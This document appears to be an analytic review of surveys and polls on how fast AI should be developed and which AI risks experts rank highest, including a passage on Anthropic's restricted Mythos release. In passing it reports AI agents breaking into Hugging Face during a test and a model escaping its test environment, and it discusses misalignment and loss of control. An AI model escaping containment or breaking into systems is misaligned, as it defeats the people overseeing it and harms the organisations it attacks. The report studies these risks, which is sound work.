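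The rest of the survey could still have affected the answers on pace. Every respondent had to answer the question about long-run impact, which gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Anyone who read it before the pace question may have felt more cautious, in which case the true share for "slower" would be below 34.7%. Even with any such effect, far more respondents chose "much faster" than "much slower".

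The extinction questions could also have affected the results on pace by changing who took part, since a sceptic who refused the survey because of them would be missing from those results. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all of them had stayed and none had preferred slower progress, the share for "slower" would have fallen to about 29%.

A little evidence suggests that some people decline such surveys because of the pace issue itself. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who did not want to take its next survey to say why, and only 12 did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI. Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as 10% of non-respondents have motives like these. Even if 10% did, and none of them wanted slower progress, the 2023 figure would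 drop only to about 32%, assuming the other non-respondents held the same mix of views as the respondents.

A broader bias would matter more. If researchers who preferred slower progress were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share was about 21%, compared with about 52% if they were half as likely. The vague invitation and the $50 payment make such large differences in response rates less plausible but do not rule them out.

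### The unpublished 2024 survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but no results on pace have turned up. AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". Her October post still listed them as "coming soon", and it was the newest post on the AI Impacts blog in May 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an April 2026 review of forecasting research, also gives the 2023 survey as the latest in the series.

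The 2024 answers would be useful even two years late. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical between surveys, so the 2024 survey probably included the one about pace. Grace and colleagues report answers to that question only for 2023, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. If about 650 people answered it in 2024, a change of more than about five points in the share choosing "slower" would be hard to attribute to chance.

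## The University College London survey, and how researchers compare with the public

In the summer of 2024, a University College London (UCL) team surveyed about 50% more AI researchers than AI Impacts had the year before. AI Impacts had mostly asked for forecasts, while the UCL team asked about hopes, worries and responsibilities. The team copied some questions from surveys of the British public to compare the two groups. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published the first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and O'Donovan and colleagues published a fuller analysis of the researchers' worries in March 2026.

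### Who took part

The team recruited through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. The team chose arXiv because researchers in companies and government use it as well as academics. It compiled a list of researchers whose papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision or language processing were posted there between January 2020 and February 2024. This group is broader than the conference authors AI Impacts surveyed, and could include a chemist who had used machine learning to predict reactions or a sociologist who studied chatbots.

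The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team sent two reminders and offered no payment. The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey. 5.3% of those invited, or 5,318 people, finished it, and the team analysed the 4,260 who had also ticked "yes" on the consent form. AI Impacts, which paid its respondents, had about twice the response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that a similar survey of AI scientists, by Luye Bao and colleagues, got a response rate of about 8%. The UCL rate is therefore ordinary for an emailed survey of this kind, but the people who answered may still not be typical.

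Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% worked in industry or the public sector. Most were men (81%), and most had a PhD (71%). Three-quarters said their job mostly involved AI. The 3,765 people who gave a country named 92 countries in total, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The team offered the survey only in English, which may be one reason China's share is low for a country that produces so much AI research.

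The answers are also old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted within a year that respondents had answered before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, were available. By the time the paper came out, the length of the software tasks that leading models could complete had grown from minutes to hours. Respondents also answered two years before the break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs, the statement by laboratory employees and Amodei's call for a slower pace. The results are most useful as a baseline from before those events.

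### "As quickly as possible"

About four in ten respondents disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. The rest presumably chose the neutral option. With 4,260 respondents, the sampling error on the first figure is about 1.5 percentage points either way.

Rejecting maximum speed is a weaker position than favouring a slowdown, although the UCL and Cybernews figures look very similar. Even a researcher who wants somewhat faster progress could reject maximum speed, perhaps to leave some money for other sciences. In the 2023 survey, only 15.6% of researchers preferred "much faster" progress, so up to 84% of a similar group might have disagreed with the UCL statement if they read it literally.

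Far fewer disagreed, which suggests that many people did not take the statement literally. Some may have read "as possible" to mean "as safety allows". Others may have agreed because they like AI research and the statement sounded supportive. People also tend to agree with pollsters' statements whatever the content, which would lower the share who disagreed.

Taken literally, the UCL result means that at most about four in ten of these respondents wanted AI development to slow down, since anyone who wanted that should have rejected maximum speed. The true share could have been much lower. The UCL and Cybernews figures could match because support for a slowdown grew between 2024 and 2026, because the two groups of respondents differed, or by coincidence.

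Opinions on pace also varied with beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most tasks at least as well as people. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Five percent of them named existential risk or alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want) as their biggest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

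The people who wanted speed need not be the same people who feared catastrophe, since 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named a worry other than catastrophe. Even so, a survey that reached more people who think AGI inevitable could find both more support for speed and more fear of catastrophe. A pollster who compared it with the UCL survey might wrongly conclude that researchers had become more polarised.

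### What worries researchers most

The open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received 3,718 answers, and another 542 people left it blank. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and refined to 51. The published shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into about 1.4 categories.

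| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Wrong or unsuitable uses of AI | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content spread by AI | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | Lost work and fewer openings | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | AI that departs from human values or escapes control | 4.0% |
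| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Speed | Rapid development of ever larger models | 1.6% |
| Slowing progress | AI research that stalls or pauses | 1.0% |

Few people worried mainly about the pace of AI. The shares in the table correspond to roughly 60 people who worried that it was too fast and 40 who worried that progress would stall.

Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, acknowledged in the article for Responsible AI UK that this takes judgement. One respondent wrote that AI is "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". The team gives this as an example of misuse, which it defines as incorrect or inappropriate use, but "in the wrong hands" could just as easily mean criminals. A different reader might have moved many answers between the top two categories. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often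 two people sorting the same answers agreed, so it is hard to judge how reliable the categories are.

The 3.4% figure for existential risk drew the most attention. O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to AI safety research's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. The headline on Karanam's article is a question about whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI, followed by "Our survey suggests not".

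That conclusion doesn't follow from a question about people's biggest worry. The 89% who did not name malicious use may still have been concerned about it. When the team let respondents choose several possible harms from a list, 77% chose misinformation, though only 8.8% named it as their biggest worry.

People also often take a danger seriously even when something else worries them more. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of researchers put the chance of extremely bad long-term outcomes, such as extinction, at 5% or more. Most of them could still truthfully have told the UCL team that they worried more about misinformation or unemployment.

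The 3.4% also depends on a narrow category. For example, the team filed the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety" (1.6%) instead. Alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) also include worries about what very capable systems might do. Added to the 3.4%, these four categories come to 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use, though overlaps probably make the true total lower. Karanam similarly writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

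Even at 12%, though, nearly nine in ten researchers named something else. The survey is good evidence that in mid-2024 the dangers of very advanced AI were seldom uppermost in researchers' minds. Karanam also found that university and industry researchers named existential risk at about the same rate, so the low figure is not just a result of surveying mostly academics.

### The team's criticism of earlier surveys

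O'Donovan and colleagues think most earlier surveys of AI researchers asked the wrong kind of question. They argue that AI Impacts treated its respondents as if expertise in AI let them foresee its effects, and that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They note that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk, and they criticise some widely reported surveys for small samples or poor design.

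The objection to forecasts has some merit. A researcher who knows how to train a model has no special knowledge of how governments or criminals will behave, and an answer of "5%" can look more considered than it was. But this does not affect the 2023 result on pace, because respondents were giving a preference. The UCL team also asked for a prediction itself when it asked whether respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and it gave no definition of AGI and no date. Respondents who agreed could have been thinking of anything from a better chatbot in 2027 to a machine scientist in 2200.

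The UCL team also had interests. Its members work in science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other, and their project was called Public Voices in AI. They set out to learn whether public debate and technology companies' priorities represented what researchers think. They concluded that policymakers should spend less effort on speculative risks and hold more dialogue with the public. The team's interests, like AI Impacts' interest in extinction, are a reason to look closely at how each team interpreted the answers it received, though they don't make either team's results wrong.

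The UCL team did not measure non-response bias, and AI Impacts did more to address it. Margaret Mitchell's suspicion about who answers emailed surveys, reported by Scientific American, applies equally to the UCL survey.

A major advantage of the UCL survey is its open question, which let respondents raise worries that a pollster might not have thought to list, such as exaggerated claims about AI (5.1%) or the public's poor understanding of it (5.4%). The team also published every category with its share, so readers who disagree with how it grouped the answers can group them differently.

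Some of the team's conclusions go further than those answers support. O'Donovan and colleagues write that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the 51% who thought AGI inevitable. Someone who worries most about criminals using AI may still expect it to outdo people at everything one day.

They also find support for the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. But the survey had no group one step removed, such as investors or managers who buy AI systems. The only more distant group in the comparison is the general public, which is much less enthusiastic about AI than the researchers are.

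### Benefits and harms

The team compared researchers with the public mainly by using a 2023 survey from the Office for National Statistics, the UK's official statistics agency. The clearest difference was that only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. O'Donovan and colleagues also report that 87% of researchers and 57% of the public thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks.

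That second comparison makes the public look more enthusiastic than it was, because it combines people who saw more benefits with people who saw an even balance. Among researchers, 54% saw more benefits and 33% saw an even balance. Among the public, 13% saw more benefits, according to Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, a summary of an article in *Nature*. That would leave about 44% who saw an even balance. So researchers were about four times as likely as the public to think AI would do more good than harm.

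The two groups agreed much more about harms. Disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime were the top three for both. Santa Cruz Works reports figures of 77% for researchers and 68% for the public on misinformation, and 65% and 71% on use of data without consent. The public's fourth harm was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less contact between people.

Researchers and the British public disagreed mainly about whether AI can benefit people. Of the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. This may affect opinions on how fast AI should be developed, since people who expect little benefit from it have little reason to mind a delay.

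Bao and colleagues, whose work O'Donovan's team describes, sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, rated both as high, compared with 21.2% of the public. This helps explain how a field so positive about AI can include many people who would like it to slow down.

These comparisons are rough because the researchers came from around the world, the public sample came from one country, and the two surveys took place about a year apart. But the team found no substantial differences on any major issue between researchers based in Britain and the rest.

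"Don't know" answers also make researchers and the public harder to compare. When the UCL team asked about training data, 47% of academic researchers said AI companies should need explicit permission from the creators of text and images. In another survey, 37% of the British public said the same, but 25% answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about 49% of each group supported requiring permission.

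### What the public thinks about the pace

O'Donovan and colleagues report no comparison between researchers and the public on the pace of AI development, so the best evidence comes from American polls. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

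NORC picks its panel members at random instead of letting people sign up, so the poll represents its population much better than most surveys of AI researchers represent theirs. The poll's margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 2.1 points, and the difference probably comes from weighting the sample to match the population.

Other polls gave similar results. In February 2026, before the summer's break-ins, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view at 63%. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults, with a margin of error of 1.6 points (Pew Research Center, 2026, question list). YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. A clear majority of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before laboratory leaders began to call for a slower pace, and there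 is little sign that those calls changed many minds.

In the Pew poll, 16% of respondents were "not sure", 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. In the AP-NORC poll, 99% chose "too fast", "about right" or "too slow". The share who said "too fast" was almost the same as in Pew's poll, while the shares for "about right" and "too slow" were eight and six points higher. Undecided people who have to choose may therefore tend to pick those two answers, though the seven months between the polls could also explain some of the difference.

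Results for smaller groups are less consistent. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was moving "too fast". In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, the figures were 71% and 66%. Trump's opposition to slowing AI may have swayed some Republicans, but the pollsters also recruit people differently. The results also differ by age. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, while YouGov found people under 45 more likely than older people to be happy with the pace.

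### Slowing and stopping

Someone who says AI is moving too fast may not want a slowdown. AP-NORC asked separately about the government's priorities, and about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. A similar share wanted the government to protect workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, according to Fortune.

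The CBS News poll, published on 18 September 2026, was closer to the Cybernews question. It found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which suggests that much of the public's unease about speed amounts to support for a slowdown.

Support for a halt looks stronger when pollsters ask about a temporary one. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published, nearly three-quarters favoured slow, regulated development and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause. The two shares total well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. A person can want a pause now and slow development afterwards, but a poll that made people choose would find less support for each. The institute campaigns for a pause, which is a reason to be careful with the pause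 figure.

In Britain, King's College London found that 66% of the public backed close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development and innovation. The wording is useful because it includes a possible drawback of regulation. But the question is still about regulation, and some of the 66% may accept slower progress without wanting it.

### What can be compared

The 2023 survey of researchers and the American polls all let people choose a slower, unchanged or faster pace, though the wording differed.

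| Survey | Who answered | Slower, or "too fast" | Present pace | Faster, or "too slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 646 AI researchers | 34.7% | 26.9% | 38.4% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Many researchers want AI developed faster, but very few members of the public do. About 27% of respondents were content with the pace in both the researchers' survey and the AP-NORC poll. The researchers who were not content split almost evenly between wanting slower and faster development, while the American public favoured "too fast" over "too slow" by eight to one. Similarly, 29% of respondents to the UCL survey wanted AI developed as quickly as possible.

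The gap at the other end is less certain. If 38.8% of the Cybernews specialists favoured a slowdown, that is about 25 points below AP-NORC's 64%, which is more than sampling error can explain. Wording might explain much of it, since it is easier to call something too fast than to ask for it to slow down. The Cybernews figure may also leave out specialists who wanted development to stop. If "more than half" of the 103 favoured slowing or stopping, the gap could shrink to around ten points.

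Comparisons of what people fear are even more likely to mislead. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News, while only 4.0% of answers in the UCL survey were about alignment and control. These figures don't show that researchers are less worried than the public, because the CBS figure counts everyone who has the worry and the UCL figure counts only those who put it first.

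A fair test would ask both groups the same question in the same month. Pew did nearly this in a 2025 study of the public and 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about AI, but O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation.

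## Human misuse compared with loss of control in expert rankings of risk

Most Cybernews respondents named human misuse as the main risk. Malicious use also came first in the University College London survey, but with only about 11% of answers. More recently, specialists in AI risk and US national security professionals have ranked the dangers of AI. Both groups put misuse at or near the top, and both saw a substantial chance that people will lose control of AI.

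### The Delphi study of 272 experts

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of Queensland in Australia asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of AI risk. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and could give reasons. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

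Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor, and reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings. But the method can't correct for who takes part. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. People who study AI risks for a living and volunteer for a long survey about them probably worry more than the average AI researcher. Only nine participants said they worked at a frontier AI company.

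For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was in the five years to September 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to society, such as the global collapse of democracy. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks may already cost more than that each year. Cyberattacks that cost $150 billion but killed nobody would therefore count as a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions" and gave the full definition only later.

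The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years under two scenarios. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, with no additional measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance. If organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10%. Three of these were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment). Even with these efforts, none of the 24 fell below 5%.

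The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for five of the risks. The last column is an interpretation and not part of the study.

| Risk | Present course | With pragmatic measures | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Human misuse or loss of control |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Human misuse |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Neither |
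| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | Loss of control |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Neither |

Dangerous capabilities ranked first, only half a percentage point ahead of weapons and cyberattacks. The 95% intervals run from about 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and from 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks, so there is little evidence of a real difference between the two.

Adding the percentages together does not give an overall chance of catastrophe. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the categories overlap and one risk can affect another.

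The percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The ranking would still be useful if the experts exaggerated every risk by a similar amount. But each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so different people judged misuse and misalignment. The ranking may therefore reflect a difference in pessimism between the 84 who claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and the 125 who claimed expertise in misalignment.

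### How the categories mix misuse and loss of control

The top risk in the Delphi study, "dangerous capabilities", includes both misuse and loss of control, so its rank doesn't show which is worse. Saeri and colleagues define it as abilities such as deception, weapons design, hacking and self-copying that could cause mass harm. That harm might come from a criminal who uses the model, a model with goals of its own, or an accident. A separate category, "weapons and cyberattacks", covers only deliberate use of AI to do harm. The researchers admit that the two categories overlap in practice, and that an AI which helps someone make a bioweapon could plausibly belong in both.

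A cleaner comparison is between weapons and cyberattacks, a form of human misuse, and misalignment, which the study describes as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. Misuse leads by about four points on the present course and three with pragmatic measures. That lead is small given that different groups rated the two risks, and the comparison leaves out whatever share of "dangerous capabilities" belongs to each side.

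News coverage obscured how close misuse and loss of control were in the rankings. Axios listed five risks as having the highest potential for catastrophe and left out misalignment. The researchers had chosen those five by average severity, which also counts lesser harms. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at about 17%, well above the 12.8% for false information, the fifth risk on the list.

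The experts also picked the three risks that worried them most out of all 24, not just those in their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked at random. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, then large-scale disinformation and surveillance with 22.1% and dangerous capabilities with 21.6%. Misalignment did not make the top five.

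That looks very different from "most" in the Cybernews survey, but the study lists weapons, disinformation and surveillance, and fraud separately, and all of these are deliberate misuse. If no expert chose both weapons and disinformation, 48.9% chose at least one of them, and people who chose only fraud would raise the total further. If the same people mostly chose all three, the total could be little more than 26.8%. Between about a quarter and more than half of these experts might therefore have chosen a single option called "human misuse". A single option would also raise the figure for loss of control, which the study splits into misalignment, dangerous capabilities and loss of human agency.

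Misuse and loss of control would still partly overlap even with better categories. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, points out that a model an adversary has tampered with may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools help against both. Misalignment can also arise in training without an adversary, and may get worse as models become more capable.

### The national security survey

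The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It invited 350 people, found through professional contacts and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for completing the survey. Of the 111 who completed it, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. IST did not try to find a representative sample and warns that people who already see AI as an important policy issue may be over-represented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, supported the project.

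72% of respondents ranked adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among the top three threats from AI to US national security. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems" tied for third with 39% each.

The question probably favoured misuse. National security professionals spend their careers thinking about adversaries, and the survey asked them specifically about threats to their country. Among the leading options, the closest to loss of control was "ceding agency", which describes people gradually handing decisions over to AI. Someone who mainly feared a model escaping its developers might not have recognised that fear in it. IST also showed everyone the options in the same order, which can affect rankings.

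The same respondents took loss of control seriously when the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) asked about it directly. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of them put it at 10% or more. Their estimates varied widely, with the middle half falling between 15% and 75%. IST's press release reported the median as "33% expected that scenario", but the figure is an estimated probability, not the share of respondents who expected it to happen.

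Respondents who put misuse first therefore didn't necessarily think loss of control was unlikely, and the same goes for the Cybernews specialists.

The survey also closed just before several incidents that might have changed the answers. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July, six days after the last responses. By early August, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic had disclosed other incidents, and *Wired* had reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had escaped from its test environment. IST's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said in the press release that she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. Misuse might well have stayed first, since it led "ceding agency" by 33 points, but its lead could have been smaller.

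The Delphi study ended even earlier, in November 2025, so neither ranking takes the summer's incidents into account.

### From human misuse to a slowdown

Even if the Cybernews respondents are right that human misuse is the main risk, that supports a slowdown only if more capable models make misuse worse, defences need time to catch up, and slowing frontier development would give them that time.

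Of the 42 specialists who answered IST's cybersecurity questions, 57% expected AI to favour attackers. Of the 25 who answered the questions on biological and chemical weapons, 52% thought AI favoured attack and only 12% thought it favoured defence. These are small groups, and some of their members doubted that a cleverer model would matter much. One argued that designing a pathogen matters far less than being able to grow, store and spread it. Another expected AI to be very good at exploiting the security gaps most organisations already have, but not to break security in new ways. Even that would make misuse worse, because many of those gaps go unexploited today only because few skilled people have time to look for them.

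Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security* reports a more cautious view from researchers at the US nuclear weapons laboratory. They think AI already lets small groups do things that once took large resources, but has not yet enabled individuals to threaten a nation's survival. They warn that this may change as models improve.

The idea that defences need time also has good support. When IST asked all its respondents about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, they most often chose speed of response (59%). How much time defenders need depends on the threat. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw in a day, while a new vaccine or a national system for spotting outbreaks can take years. A slowdown of a few months could therefore improve software security noticeably but add very little protection against a pandemic.

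Slowing frontier AI development is much less certain to provide that time. A developer can also protect people by restricting who uses a model, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model might be capable of powering cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. It therefore set up Project Glasswing, a programme that gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations access to the model so that they could look for flaws in their own products.

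Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model. It expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people less committed to using them safely. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that a draft announcement leaked beforehand had more bluntly predicted a wave of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

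Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious software flaws by 22 May. Checking, reporting and fixing flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of securing software. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, and they had fixed 75. Several maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes.

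This is strong evidence that defenders need time. It also suggests they need more people, since a delay does little to help a project whose two volunteers are already overwhelmed. If Anthropic had paid for programmers' time instead of giving credits for model use, some of those flaws might have been fixed sooner.

Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move", complained that almost none of the dangerous flaws had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

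If Schneier is right about the other models, the restriction delayed attackers less than it seemed to, because they could have found many of the same flaws without Mythos. The research group Epoch AI partly supported each side in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

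Outsiders also had trouble following the repairs. Anthropic published a record of the flaws it had reported on 22 May, but did not update it until the programme was nearly five months old, according to Garrity (2026), a security researcher who had tracked the programme from the start.

The head start was short. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* reported that Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. But on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced access for about 150 more organisations only a week earlier. Those organisations may still have had an advantage, because Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

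Anthropic had delayed the public release of a powerful model without slowing development. Delaying release protects against human misuse because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, unless someone steals it. It works less well against loss of control, which can begin before release. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test at the time. So specialists who worry mainly about misuse have a reason to prefer slower releases to slower development, while those who worry mainly about loss of control have more reason to want development itself to slow.

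### Safeguards and open-weight models

A developer can also release a model to everyone and block dangerous uses, for example by refusing certain requests and closing the accounts of people who keep making them. The Delphi experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% on the present course and 12% if practical measures were taken, with no mention of a slowdown.

The remaining 12% is still high. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They did not ask the experts which measures would work, and they described the second scenario so briefly that each expert may have imagined different policies. For catastrophic risks that ordinary measures cannot reduce, they mention restricting deployment, pausing frontier development, and helping society adapt. Their study gives no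 evidence on which of these is best.

Restricted access and safeguards share a serious weakness: they depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. The Los Alamos researchers think the availability of open models is one reason misuse will be hard to prevent.

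Whether a slowdown would also delay powerful open-weight models, as its supporters can argue, depends on who slows down. Suppose a leading laboratory would finish a model with strong hacking skills in January and immediately give it to defenders, and an open-weight developer would publish an equally good one in September. Defenders would have eight months to fix their software before attackers got the same tool. If only the leading laboratory slowed down, and finished in April, attackers would still get their model in September but defenders would have just five months, so the slowdown would help attackers.

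If both developers slowed by three months, attackers would have to wait until December. Defenders would keep their eight months with the new model and gain three months to prepare with older ones. The case for a slowdown as protection against misuse is therefore much stronger if open-weight developers, many of them in China, slow down too. A slowdown by the leaders alone might still delay the others a little, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and from their models' answers. But the others may not be far behind. IST cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the gap between American and Chinese models at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023.

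Agreement among rivals would be hard to reach. Peter Slattery, one of the Delphi researchers, said that competition gives laboratories and governments little incentive to slow down, and that laws and treaties may become necessary (University of Queensland). IST's respondents were less hopeful about such agreements, rating international coordination last among ways to reduce catastrophic risks and testing and technical safeguards first.

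### Defenders need capable AI too

A slowdown also has a downside for defenders. When IST asked where AI could most benefit national security, 78% of respondents chose cybersecurity and defence capabilities, the most common answer. Of those who answered the cybersecurity questions, 88% expected AI to significantly improve or transform cyber defence. Even if attackers gain more at first, a long slowdown could delay tools that would eventually put defenders ahead.

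A slowdown would not harm all organizations equally. A large bank has security staff who could put a better model to work within days. A rural water company might have one overworked administrator and computers that nobody has updated for years. One IST respondent named such operators of essential services as the targets most at risk. Extra time to install ordinary updates might help the water company more than a better model it has no staff to use, so a slowdown could benefit it while holding back the bank.

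A compromise would be to give defenders new models before everyone else, as Anthropic did. To reach the water company, though, a developer would probably have to work through the firms that supply its software, because vetting thousands of small organisations one by one would take too long.

IST's survey is a rough test of whether people who fear misuse want a slowdown. Fifty-six respondents estimated both the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe and the highest risk they thought society should accept, and 61% of them put the risk at or above that limit. But when IST asked all respondents about the balance between speed and safety in AI development, 38% chose "balanced", 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

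Since 72% of respondents ranked misuse among their top three threats, at least 40% must have done so without leaning towards safety, assuming nearly everyone answered both questions. Some of them may have thought slowing down would help China more than it would hurt criminals. Others, especially those who chose "balanced", might have accepted a modest slowdown if IST had asked about one directly.

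## What laboratory staff and leaders have asked for, and the objections

People who build frontier AI have mostly given their views on the pace of its development in interviews, open letters and essays. These include reasons that a multiple-choice survey would miss, but they are poor evidence of how many people share a view.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, almost a year before the staff statement. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies and four had left one. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked at other technology companies or nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether AI would automate AI research and what would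 follow.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought it would bring other dangers sooner. Eighteen interviewees said it would amplify AI risks in general, and 17 feared that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind.

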